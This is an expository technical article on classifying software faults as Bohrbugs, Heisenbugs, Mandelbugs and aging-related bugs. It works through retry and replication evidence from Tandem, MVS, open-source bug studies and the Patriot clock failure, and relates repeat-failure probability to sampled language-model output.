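# Bohrbugs, Heisenbugs and Mandelbugs as a classification for failures of learned components

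## Faults, failures, retries and sampled output

Software engineers classify defects as Bohrbugs, Heisenbugs or Mandelbugs according to what happens when someone repeats the operation that failed. A Bohrbug produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. A Heisenbug's failure usually disappears on a second try. A Mandelbug works in such a complex way that its failures look random. The difference matters because the easiest remedy for an unreliable program is to run it again, which helps only if the failure does not recur. The computer scientist Jim Gray argued in 1985 that most defects left in mature software cause failures that a retry clears.

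Engineers coined the names Bohrbug, Heisenbug and Mandelbug for faults in programs that people write as explicit rules. Many systems now also contain learned components, such as language models, whose behavior comes from fitting to data. A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. This looks like a Heisenbug, but how closely it resembles one depends on how programs fail and how language models produce text.

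### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard vocabulary. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Many faults lie dormant for long periods until some input activates them, and many errors disappear before they affect anything a user can see.

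A line of code from a well-known experiment shows all three. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students each write a program that reads simulated radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. In one program a routine that needed the coordinates of three points received them like this:

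`sam3pts(x[i], y[i], x[j], y[i], x[k], y[k])`

The fourth item should have been `y[j]`. The wrong letter is the fault, and it has no effect until the line runs. The routine may then receive a point in the wrong place, which is an error. A failure follows only if the misplaced point changes one of the program's 241 yes-or-no results, which happened in 1,297 of a million tests. Repeating any of those 1,297 tests would reproduce the failure, since the input alone determines what this line does.

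Another student's program contained a function that, along one path, never assigned a return value, so it returned whatever was in that memory location. Knight and Leveson found the result acceptable on some calls and wrong on others, and the program failed 607 of the million tests. Retrying the same input could well succeed, because the memory may hold a different value by then. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "solid" if engineers can reproduce its activation and "elusive" if they cannot do so systematically. They judge that most development faults remaining in large, complex software are elusive, because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

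### Retry, replication, voting and design diversity

Engineers use extra attempts in four basic ways. A retry runs the same program again on the same task. Replication keeps a second, identical copy ready, usually on another machine, and hands it the task when the original fails. Voting runs several copies or versions on every task and takes the majority answer, so nobody has to identify which one went wrong. Design diversity replaces identical copies with programs that different people write to the same specification.

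All four arrangements are appealing because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. Suppose each attempt fails on one task in 100. If attempts fail independently, so that knowing one failed doesn't change the odds that another will, two in a row fail on one task in 10,000, and at least two out of three fail on about three in 10,000. If the attempts always fail on the same tasks, every arrangement still fails on one task in 100, the same as a single attempt.

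Treating hardware failures as independent is often a fair first approximation, because two discs rarely wear out in the same hour. Copies of a program, however, contain the same faults. Avižienis and colleagues conclude that identical copies are adequate against elusive faults if the system first returns to an earlier saved state, but that solid faults require separate designs.

Separate designs can also fail together, which the launch experiment was designed to test. The students worked at two universities and were told not to discuss the project with each other, but two or more of their programs failed on the same input in 1,255 of the million tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data, gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. Some of the shared failures occurred because more than one student forgot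 that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entrance test. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the programming language made almost no difference. Shape of Code counted the joint failures within each language and found between 424 and 426 in all three, so at least 416 of the 429 inputs caused joint failures in every language. Ron and colleagues trace many of these shared failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification.

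Majority voting still reduced failures by a factor of about three on average. A single program failed an average of 387 times in the million tests, and a group of three failed an average of 131 times. More than two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. If the 48 programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once, a reduction by a factor of several hundred.

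### The repeat-failure probability

One number captures how much a second attempt is worth. Write p for the probability that a component fails on a demand, meaning one occasion on which a system calls on it. Write r for the repeat-failure probability: the probability that a second attempt fails, given that the first attempt at the same task failed. Then

P(both attempts fail) = p × r

and one retry divides the failure rate by p / (p × r) = 1/r. This is the retry factor. Take a component that fails once in 100 demands. If r is 0.25, a retry brings it to one failure in 400, a factor of 4. Independence is the special case in which r equals p, and the factor is then 100. For a Bohrbug r is 1, and so is the factor.

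The formula assumes that something detects the first failure and that the second attempt starts from a clean state. It covers only one retry. Tasks that have failed twice are usually harder on average than tasks that have failed once, so a third attempt needs its own conditional probability of failure, which is likely to be higher than r.

When the second attempt comes from a different program, its value depends on how often that program fails on the inputs the first program failed on, which its overall failure rate may not predict. In Knight and Leveson's table of joint failures, version 8, written in Virginia, failed 323 of the million tests. Two possible backups from the California group are version 20, which failed 936 tests, and version 22, which failed 9,656, the most of all 27 versions. If failures were independent, version 20 would give a retry factor of more than 1,000. But it failed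 all 323 tests that version 8 failed, so r is 1 and it is useless as a backup for version 8. Version 22 failed only 36 of them, so r is about 0.11 and the retry factor is 9.

### How a language model produces its output

A language model builds its text from tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the cycle that produces each one. From the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

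P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a positive number that sets how strongly the scores count. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The line from 0 to 1 can then be divided into stretches, one for each token, each as long as that token's probability. To sample a token, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose stretch contains it. It adds that token to the text and repeats the cycle.

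Now suppose that only two tokens are in play, one right and one wrong, and that the right one scores higher by 2. The formula reduces to

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(2 / T))

At T = 1 this is 1 / (1 + 7.39), or 0.12. If the wrong token scores higher by 2, its probability is 0.88 and the right token's is 0.12.

| Temperature | P(wrong) if the right token scores 2 higher | P(wrong) if the wrong token scores 2 higher |
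|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

A lower temperature makes the model more consistent, which helps only when the top-scoring token is correct. If that token is wrong, a temperature near 0 makes a likely failure certain.

If this one token decides whether the task succeeds, the table also shows how much a retry helps. When the right token is more likely at T = 1, the share of repeated runs on this input that fail, θ(x), is 0.12. A fresh draw after a failure fails with the same probability, so r is also 0.12 and the retry factor is a little over 8. When the wrong token is more likely, r is 0.88 and the factor is 1.14. Both failures come from a random draw, and someone who saw only the two wrong answers could not tell them apart.

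A single sampled token can determine much of what an agent does. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. With their made-up scores, at T = 1, the agent looks up the customer's order with probability 0.64 and passes the case to a human with probability 0.20. Everything that follows, including what the agent learns from the order database, depends on which action is sampled.

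The random numbers are pseudo-random, meaning that a deterministic procedure generates the whole sequence from a starting number called the seed. With the same model, text, settings and arithmetic, the same seed gives the same output token for token. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script for checking this with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A retry that reuses the seed under these conditions repeats the failure, so r is 1 even if the output looked random. The retry can succeed only if it uses new random numbers.

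Users of several recent commercial models cannot adjust the temperature. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does not support the setting, according to LiteLLM's developer guide *Day 0 Support*, and Claude 5 Sonnet ignores it, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message showing a GPT-5 model rejecting every temperature except the default of 1. OpenAI also appears to be withdrawing the seed parameter. In another thread on the forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reports that OpenAI has deprecated it in one interface and left it out of another. When users control neither setting, the provider's choices determine how much one run differs from the next.

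Greedy decoding, which always chooses the top-scoring token, removes random sampling but not all variation in the output. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish sampling, which an operator can switch off, from small numerical differences on shared servers, which persist at temperature 0.

A model's failures may therefore come from an unlucky draw, from scores that favor the wrong answer, or from the machinery around the model, and r can be anywhere from nearly 0 to 1. Engineers who put such a model into a larger system need a value for r in their risk model, which estimates how often the whole system will fail. They also need to know which of the model's failures a second run would clear, and what the risk model may assume about those failures.

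## Gray's Bohrbugs and Heisenbugs, and the evidence on retrying software

Jim Gray made his case for retries while working at Tandem Computers, which built machines to keep running when one of their parts failed. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) examined seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 Tandem systems, covering over 1,300 system-years of operation. Customers reported 166 failures, or one per system every 7.8 years. Gray thought customers reported only about half of failures, so the true interval was probably nearer four years. Conventional systems of the time failed about once every two weeks.

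About a third of the reported failures came from new products that still had recurring problems. Gray excluded these and failures of disks that had no duplicate, then sorted the remaining 107 by cause. System administration, which includes maintenance and operators' mistakes, accounted for 42%, software for 25%, hardware for 18% and the environment, mainly power cuts, for 14%. Tandem's own programs accounted for 21 of the 25 percentage points for software and customers' programs for 4, though Gray guessed that customers reported only 30% of the failures in their own programs. Five years later, in *A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990*, Gray (1990) attributed 62% of reported outages to software. Hardware and maintenance had become more reliable by then, which increases the share of outages from other causes.

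These percentages cover only the failures that got past Tandem's defenses. Gray estimated that about one bug per thousand lines survived testing, so Tandem's 4 million lines of code contained several thousand. Yet software stopped a given system only about once in 50 years. Gray argued that this was because the machines retried failed operations and the second attempt usually worked.

### Why testing might leave mostly Heisenbugs

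Engineers already knew that most hardware faults are transient. Memory circuits correct flipped bits and networks resend garbled messages, and estimates of how much these techniques lengthened the time between failures ranged from 5 to 100 times. Gray conjectured that faults in production software are also mostly transient, so a failed operation will usually succeed if the system resets the program to a clean state and tries again.

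Gray reasoned that bugs that cause a failure every time are easy to find and reproduce, so design reviews, trial releases and months of use remove nearly all of them. The remaining bugs cause failures only when an unusual coincidence occurs. Gray listed odd hardware conditions, limits such as full storage or an overflowing counter, and race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. The coincidence has usually passed by the second attempt.

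Some made-up numbers show how thoroughly testing must remove Bohrbugs for the conjecture to hold. Suppose a new program contains 900 Bohrbugs and 100 Heisenbugs, and testing removes 99% of the Bohrbugs but only 30% of the Heisenbugs. That leaves 9 Bohrbugs and 70 Heisenbugs, so nearly nine in ten remaining bugs are Heisenbugs. Now suppose the next release adds untested code with 90 Bohrbugs and 10 Heisenbugs. Bohrbugs outnumber Heisenbugs again, 99 to 80. The conjecture therefore applies to mature, heavily tested software that changes slowly, which is the kind of software Gray stated it for.

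Gray took the names from physics. Bohrbugs are solid, like Niels Bohr's model of the atom. The name Heisenbug refers to Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because investigating such a bug may disturb the conditions that caused it. This comparison fits Lindsay's sense of Heisenbug, a fault that changes its behavior when observed, better than it fits Gray's.

### Process pairs, checkpoints and transactions

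A system has to detect a failure before it can retry, so Tandem's programmers made their programs fail-fast. Each process (a running program) checked its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures, and stopped as soon as it found something wrong. Processes shared no memory and communicated only by messages, so a damaged process could not directly overwrite another's data.

Stopping early makes a program safer but less available, so something else has to take over. Bartlett (1981), in *A NonStop Kernel*, described Tandem's solution, the process pair, which has a primary process on one processor and a backup on another. Processors regularly sent each other "I'm alive" messages. When a processor stopped sending them, the backups of its primary processes took over. On the systems that Lee and Iyer studied in *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System* (1995), this usually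 happened within about 10 seconds.

The method used to keep the backup up to date with the primary affects which failures the pair can survive. In a lockstep design, two processors execute the same instructions at the same time, so if one breaks, the other continues. But if the program contains a bug, both copies reach the faulty instruction with the same data in memory and after the same events, and both fail. Lockstep removes the small differences between attempts that would have let the second one succeed. It therefore tolerates no Heisenbugs, and r is 1, as it is for a language model that retries with the same seed.

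In checkpointing, the primary process sends the backup a record of its progress before each major event, and the backup continues from the last record if the primary stops. In one version Gray described, programmers wrote the checkpoints by hand, which worked well but was difficult. In another, the operating system saved every message and replayed them all to the backup, which was easier for programmers but seemed to send much more data. In a third, the primary sent a logical description of each update instead of copying the raw contents of its memory. This halved the number of messages at Tandem and made a bug in the primary less likely to corrupt the backup too.

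The simplest backup knows nothing about the interrupted task. It starts with an empty memory, which makes it easy to program, but the failed primary may have left a database half changed. Gray solved this with transactions, groups of operations that either all take effect or all leave no trace. Take a transfer of $100 between two accounts:

1. A request arrives, and the program begins a transaction.
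2. The program subtracts $100 from the first account. The system logs the change so that it can reverse it.
3. The program fails before adding $100 to the second account.
4. The backup takes over, and the system uses the log to put the $100 back.
5. The backup starts again from the original request.

The retry now begins from a consistent database and a fresh process, and the customer doesn't lose $100. Application programmers only have to mark where each transaction begins and ends. People who write the operating system kernel, some device drivers or the transaction mechanism still have to program their checkpoints by hand.

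### Gray's two measurements

To find out how often a retry worked, Gray examined the error logs of the spooler, the program that queues print jobs, on several dozen Tandem systems. When a spooler process detected a fault, it stopped and its partner retried the operation. Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug if the partner failed too, and found one among 132 software faults. On the scale introduced earlier, r is 1/132 and one retry cuts the failure rate by a factor of 132.

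One repeat failure is too few to estimate that factor precisely. If the 132 faults were independent events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 to 5,000. The log also came from one mature program and contained only faults that the program caught. A job that printed the wrong page without setting off a check would not appear in it.

Gray took a second figure from a study of MVS/XA, an IBM mainframe operating system. Many parts of MVS had recovery routines, code that ran after a failure and tried to keep the system going. These routines succeeded 76% of the time, which makes r 0.24 and the factor 4.2, so Gray credited them with extending the time between failures fourfold. However, only about 90% of the software faults had a recovery routine. If the system failed on the rest, the success rate falls to 0.9 × 0.76, or 68%, and the factor to 3.2.

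A recovery routine also differs from a retry, because its programmer can write it to repair particular damage. The 76% counts cases in which the system kept running, whether or not the interrupted operation ever succeeded. The evidence was also narrow. *On the Reliability of the IBM MVS/XA Operating System* (Mourad and Andrews, 1987), a later version of the study Gray cited, covered two IBM 3081 machines. *Software fault tolerance in computer operating systems* (Iyer and Lee, 1994) found that recovery routines nearly doubled MVS's ability to tolerate faults, but that the system still had almost a 50% chance of failing when a critical job was involved, which makes the equivalent factor for those jobs only about 2.

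### 139 bugs in Apache, GNOME and MySQL

In 2000, two computer scientists at the University of Michigan tested the conjecture on the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop environment and the MySQL database, which are open-source and have public bug reports. They found 139 distinct serious bugs in released versions, counting a bug as serious if it made a program crash, hang, return an error or become insecure. The 50 Apache bugs came from a database of 5,220 reports and the 45 GNOME bugs from about 500 reports. They found the 44 MySQL bugs by searching a mailing-list archive of about 44,000 messages for words such as "crash" and "died".

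They then asked how each bug depended on the program's operating environment, meaning the hardware, the operating system, other programs and the timing of users' requests. They excluded the requests themselves, because a user who wants a particular web page will still want it after a crash.

| How the failure depends on the environment | Apache | GNOME | MySQL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 36 | 39 | 38 | 113 |
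| On a condition likely to persist | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| On a transient condition | 7 | 3 | 2 | 12 |

Bugs in the top row cause a failure whenever the program receives the same requests. One version of Apache crashed on very long web addresses, and MySQL crashed when asked to count the rows of an empty table. Bugs in the middle row cause a failure only under a particular condition that will probably still be present on a retry, such as a full disk or a log file at its maximum size. Only the bugs in the bottom row fit Gray's description of a Heisenbug. They depend on conditions that change by themselves, such as a slow name server or a user pressing "stop" halfway through a download.

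The researchers based the three classes on the claim that a program always does the same thing if its environment is exactly the same. The claim covers race conditions too. Two threads of one program can finish in either order, but the order depends on when the clock interrupts the processor, and the clock is outside the program. On this view a retry can succeed only if something in the environment has changed, so sorting bugs by their dependence on the environment also sorts them by whether a retry might help.

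The result was very different from Gray's. A retry would probably clear 12 of the 139 bugs, which makes r 127/139, or 0.91, and the retry factor 1.09. The factor is 1.16 for Apache, 1.07 for GNOME and 1.05 for MySQL. The researchers acknowledged that whether a condition will persist is partly a matter of judgment. They treated a full process table as transient because a recovery system would probably kill the stuck processes, but they treated a shortage of file descriptors (the handles a program uses to access its open files) as persistent. These choices make little difference to the overall factor, which would rise only to 1.23 even if all 14 bugs in the middle row were transient.

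In Apache and MySQL, the share of Bohrbugs also stayed about the same from one release to the next. It should have fallen if testing and use gradually filter out Bohrbugs, as Gray argued. The researchers suggested that programmers were adding features too quickly for the software to mature, much as in the made-up release above.

One weakness of the comparison is that they counted bugs and Gray counted failures. A bug that strikes every day matters more to reliability than one that strikes once a year, but each adds one to the table. If every transient bug caused k times as many failures as each of the others, then

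r = 127 / (127 + 12k)

k would have to be about 34 to match the MVS figure of 0.24, and nearly 1,400 to match the spooler log. The researchers thought the difference might run the other way, with Heisenbugs scarce in the reports because they rarely cause failures. They also noted that people may not report failures they can't reproduce, which would make transient bugs look rarer than they are. They worked from written reports and did not run the programs under a recovery system, so they could have misclassified a bug if its report left out some condition in the environment.

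Gray and the Michigan researchers also meant different things by a retry. Gray meant resetting the program and repeating the last operation. The Michigan researchers assumed a recovery system that knows nothing about the application and must therefore restore everything the application had in memory, including any damage. They also treated the whole sequence of requests as fixed. One of their 113 environment-independent bugs was a memory leak in Apache, which took several hours to build up and then made the server freeze or die when an administrator rotated its logs. In another, MySQL crashed if a command to flush its tables followed a command to lock them. In both cases, a freshly started server that received only the last command would probably have kept running. The researchers described only 15 of the 113 bugs individually, too few to estimate how many a full reset would avoid. Still,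 a retry factor of 1.09 is probably too low for Gray's kind of retry.

### What Tandem's backups survived

Lee and Iyer studied field data on real takeovers, using 200 problem reports from four months of 1991. Each report described a processor that had stopped, apparently because of a fault in Tandem's GUARDIAN operating system. Analysts confirmed a software fault in 153 of the reports and suspected one in another 26. Some of these reports described the same incident, so together they covered 174 software failures. Five were special or unclear cases. In 138 of the other 169, or 82%, only one processor stopped and the rest of the system kept running. The study is known for this figure, which gives an r of 0.18 and a retry factor of 5.5.

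The 82% measures how often customers kept their system, which includes much more than successful retries. Lee and Iyer worked out why each of the 138 failures had stayed confined to one processor:

- In 40, the backup repeated the failed task and the fault did not cause another failure.
- In 28, the backup never had to repeat the task. An operator's command to add a device, for example, did not pass automatically to the backup.
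- In 22, the process that failed was itself a backup, often because of bugs that the process-pair mechanism had introduced.
- In 26, analysts never found the fault.
- The last 22 either defied classification or involved damage that came to light only after the task had finished.

One of the 40 successful retries began when a primary process asked for a buffer, a block of memory for temporary data. Its processor was busy and had none free, but because of a bug, the memory manager reported success anyway. The primary then used an invalid address, and the processor stopped. The backup probably made the same request on the other processor and got a buffer because that processor had one free. Two processors running in lockstep would both have run out. Lee and Iyer attributed much of Tandem's fault tolerance to such differences between loosely coupled processors.

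Lee and Iyer also calculated stricter versions of their figure. When they excluded the 28 tasks that no backup repeated, 110 of 141 failures (78%) were survivable. When they also excluded the 22 failures of backups, the rate fell to 88 of 119 (74%), and the retry factor was 3.8. They noted that the true rate might be higher, because experienced Tandem engineers believed that customers left about 80% of software failures unreported and that most of these stopped only one processor. If so, the system may have survived as many as 96% of all software failures, a factor of about 27.

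The Michigan researchers accepted that Tandem's systems had survived these failures but denied that a general-purpose retry explained it. They excluded cases in which the backup started from a different state, never repeated the task, or was the only process affected, and classed 29% of Tandem's software faults as transient. If retries succeeded at that rate, r would be 0.71 and the retry factor only 1.4.

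The exclusions are fair, but 29% is the wrong figure to use. It appears to be Lee and Iyer's 40 successful retries divided by all 138 survivable failures. That total still includes the cases the Michigan researchers wanted to exclude, and it omits every case in which the backup failed too. A retry rate should compare successful retries with unsuccessful ones. Lee and Iyer found 17 failures in which the same fault stopped both the primary and its backup. With the 40 successes, that makes r 17/57, or 0.30, and the retry factor 3.4. About six of the successes depended on the state of memory, like the missing buffer. The Michigan researchers would exclude those too, which lowers the factor to about 3. If all 40 successes are kept and all 24 cases in which a backup failed to continue count as unsuccessful retries, including four in which a different fault struck during the takeover, the factor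 is 2.7.

Tandem's records also help with the problem of counting bugs instead of failures. The backups there did almost as well against newly discovered faults as against recurrences of faults that customers had already reported. A second processor stopped in 9 of 39 cases with new faults and in 19 of 103 recurrences, equivalent to retry factors of 4.3 and 5.4. This comparison matters because most of the failures were recurrences, so a few common faults could in principle have dominated the results.

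Classifying bugs by type would also have underestimated how often the backups succeeded. Only 14 of the 100 distinct faults Lee and Iyer identified were races or timing problems, and the Michigan researchers cited this low share to support their own result. But races and timing explain fewer than half of the 40 successful retries. The others succeeded because the backup's memory was in a different state, because a hardware error did not recur, or for other reasons that can't be inferred from the type of bug alone.

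Part of the gap between Tandem and the open-source programs is probably real. The Michigan researchers suggested that Tandem tested its software more thoroughly than most developers did, which would have removed more Bohrbugs than Heisenbugs. They also noted that an operating system deals more directly with hardware than an application, so more of its failures depend on temporary conditions. The first explanation supports Gray's reasoning about testing but limits the software it applies to.

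### The results on one scale

| Evidence | Repeat-failure probability, r | Retry factor, 1/r |
|---|---|---|
| Tandem spooler log | 0.008 | 132 |
| MVS faults with a recovery routine | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| MVS faults, counting those without a routine as failures | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| MVS failures involving critical jobs | about 0.5 | about 2 |
| GUARDIAN, all classified failures | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| GUARDIAN, adjusted for suspected under-reporting | 0.04 | 27 |
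| GUARDIAN, successful retries against repeats of the same fault | 0.30 | 3.4 |
| Apache, GNOME and MySQL bugs | 0.91 | 1.09 |

The factors range from 1.09 to 132, but only some measure the same thing. The spooler log and the third GUARDIAN row come closest to r as defined earlier, because both count real second attempts at failed work. The MVS figures and the other GUARDIAN figures measure whether a system kept running. The open-source figure is a forecast from bug reports, and it counts a bug that affected thousands of users the same as one that affected a few.

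All the field measurements start with a failure that the software detected, and the Michigan researchers looked for bugs with obvious symptoms such as crashes and hangs. None of these studies estimates how often retrying would correct a plausible but wrong answer that no check had caught.

For a tested operating system with loosely coupled backups, the most useful estimate is the factor of 3.4 from GUARDIAN. It is based on 57 failures, and if they were independent, its 95% confidence interval is about 2.3 to 5.1. Applying the spooler's factor of 132 to such a system would predict at least 25 times fewer double failures than these data support.

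## Mandelbugs and aging-related bugs in Grottke and Trivedi's classification

Michael Grottke and Kishor Trivedi, reliability researchers at Duke University, classified faults by what makes their failures hard to reproduce, rather than by the outcome of a second attempt, as Gray had. Their 2005 paper, *Software faults, software aging and software rejuvenation*, compared the existing definitions, and they presented their scheme to a wider readership in 2007.

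In this scheme, a Bohrbug consistently causes a failure under well-defined conditions. A Mandelbug's activation or error propagation is so complex that its failures can look chaotic or random. Activation is the step in which faulty code produces an error, and propagation is the chain of further errors that ends in a failure. Mandelbugs are named after Benoît Mandelbrot, a mathematician who studied fractals. The two classes are complements, and Hanmer, who adopts the scheme in *Software Rejuvenation*, treats every software fault as one or the other.

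### Time lags and indirect factors

One source of complexity is a long delay between activation and failure. Weiss, Gautham and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems*, follow an example through six states of a small program. Faulty code gives one variable a wrong value. Two steps later the program uses that value to calculate a second variable, which is also wrong. The program then overwrites the first variable. When the second variable finally produces a wrong output, nothing left in memory identifies the faulty code. A user who repeats only the last action before the failure may not reproduce it, because the fault was activated earlier.

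The other source is indirect factors, which affect whether an input causes a failure but are not part of the input itself. Hanmer lists three kinds:

- **The environment.** The bug in Tandem's memory manager did harm only when the processor had no free buffer.
- **Timing.** Luu, in *Notes on concurrency bugs*, gives an example from MySQL. One thread checks that a piece of status text exists and then prints it. If another thread clears the text between the check and the printing, the first thread tries to print something that is no longer there.
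- **The order of operations.** One of the MySQL bugs in the Michigan study caused a crash when a command to flush the tables followed a command to lock them.

A retry works so well against the timing bug because it is as unlikely to fail as the first attempt. Suppose the gap between the check and the printing lasts a microsecond, and the other thread clears the text about once a millisecond, at unpredictable moments. Then about one attempt in 1,000 fails, so r is 0.001 and the retry factor is 1,000.

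Other Mandelbugs have a much higher r. In the Michigan study, 26 of the 139 bugs depended on the program's environment, which makes them Mandelbugs in this classification. But 14 of the 26 depended on a condition that would probably still be there on a retry, such as a full disk. For all 26, r is 14/26, or 0.54, and the retry factor is 1.9. An engineer who identifies a fault as a Mandelbug therefore knows that a retry could succeed, but not how likely that is.

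### Lindsay's Heisenbugs

The word "Heisenbug" already had two meanings when Grottke and Trivedi wrote. In *Bruce Lindsay Speaks Out* (Winslett, 2005), Lindsay, a database researcher at IBM, said the term came from his work with Gray on an operating system in Berkeley. They had a bug that went away every time they turned on a measurement, which reminded Lindsay of what physicists said about measurements disturbing the thing they measure. ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Bruce Lindsay* gives two common causes of such bugs, which are programs running at the same time and the way data happens to be laid out in memory.

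Adding a line of code that prints a message can disturb both. According to Weiss and colleagues, such a line takes several milliseconds of processor time, and threads sharing one console may wait for each other. These delays can easily make a race that depends on a gap of a microsecond disappear. Some Arm processors contain a tracing unit that sends a message in hundreds of nanoseconds, which disturbs the timing far less.

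A fault can be a Heisenbug in Gray's sense but not in Lindsay's, or the reverse. Suppose a program reads one item past the end of a list, and the next location in memory holds a harmful value on every run. Every retry fails, so Gray would have counted this as a Bohrbug. If a programmer adds a print statement, the data may move and the failure may vanish, which makes the fault a Heisenbug in Lindsay's sense. Tandem's missing buffer was a Heisenbug in Gray's sense but not in Lindsay's, because the retry succeeded but watching the first processor would not have freed a buffer.

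Grottke and Trivedi kept the name Heisenbug for Lindsay's sense and made these faults a subset of Mandelbugs, because looking for such a bug changes the system-internal environment, which makes the failure go away. Gray's Heisenbugs overlap heavily with Mandelbugs, and writers had used both names for the same faults, but the categories differ because a Mandelbug that depends on a lasting condition can cause a failure on every retry.

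Usage of "Heisenbug" is still mixed. *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (2025) follows Grottke and Trivedi in treating Heisenbugs as a subtype of Mandelbugs. *Black-Box Bug-Amplification for Multithreaded Software* (2025) applies the word to any bug that appears nondeterministically, which is closer to Gray's usage.

### Aging-related bugs and the Patriot clock

Some programs fail more often, or run more slowly, the longer they have been running. Grottke and Trivedi attribute this to aging-related bugs, all of which they classify as Mandelbugs. They offer two explanations for why this happens even though the code doesn't change. Errors may accumulate, as when a program keeps claiming memory and never releases it, or the running time itself may affect how likely a fault is to become active.

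The Apache memory leak from the Michigan study is an example of accumulation. The Michigan researchers classed it as independent of the environment, but it is a Mandelbug under Grottke and Trivedi's definitions. The two classifications differ here even though both are meant to show which failures a system can recover from.

The best-known case of aging involved a Patriot air-defense battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. On February 25, 1991, the battery failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US government's audit office, the GAO, explains how the system's running time caused the failure.

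After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and searched only that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculates that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. After t seconds of running, the converted time was therefore short by

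error = t / 2²⁰ = t / 1,048,576

After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, this comes to 0.34 seconds. GAO's table shows how far the range gate moved as a result:

| Hours since the last restart | Time error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a missile traveling at 2,000 meters per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO elsewhere gives for a Scud, the last figure would be about 575 meters.

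Skeel points out that rounding alone does not explain the failure. To track a missile, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, so it subtracts one clock time from another. If both times are short by one part in a million, so is the difference. For pulses one second apart, this error would shift the range gate by about two millimeters.

A later change to the software kept the errors from canceling. Programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine to cope with fast ballistic missiles. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the full error of 0.34 seconds.

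The Patriot's clock kept an exact count, and the computer converted that count from scratch each time, so the rounding error grew only because the count grew. Grottke and Trivedi assign the fault to the subtype in which running time affects activation. This fits the arithmetic better than Weiss and colleagues' description of a rounding error that continued to propagate, which suggests that the error accumulated.

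Repeating the calculation would not have helped, because the clock would still have read 100 hours. An identical backup started at the same time would also have failed, so r is 1 for both kinds of second attempt. A second attempt could have succeeded only if it reset the clock. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, after which the battery could have tracked the missile.

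Two weeks before the attack, the Army had Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after 8 hours of running. Patriot officials said that the system would lose a Scud at a shift of 50%. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50% after about 20 hours, but Army officials did not make this calculation. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

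A battery that runs for 100 hours without a restart cannot track a Scud for the last 80. Restarting it every 8 hours would have kept the shift to 20% or less, with up to 90 seconds of downtime per restart, or 0.3% of the total time.

### Remove, retry, replicate or rejuvenate

Grottke and Trivedi match each class to a remedy:

| Class | Main remedy | Condition for the remedy to work |
|---|---|---|
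| Bohrbug | Find and remove it before release | Testers can reproduce the failure |
| Mandelbug | Retry, restart, or switch to a replica | The second attempt meets different conditions |
| Aging-related bug | Rejuvenate the system | The failure rate rises with running time |

Rejuvenation means restarting a program before it fails. Let h(t) be the failure rate of a program that has been running for t hours. A restart replaces h(t) with h(0), which helps only if h(t) is higher than h(0). If the rate is constant, a restart causes downtime without reducing the failure rate.

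Hanmer argues that planned restarts also cause less disruption than recovery after a crash, because nobody has to detect and locate a fault first. A monitoring program can trigger the restart. In one of Hanmer's examples, it restarts a web server if processor use stays above 80% for five checks in a row. Rejuvenation does not help with Bohrbugs, but it occasionally prevents failures from other Mandelbugs, if the restart happens to clear an error before it causes a failure.

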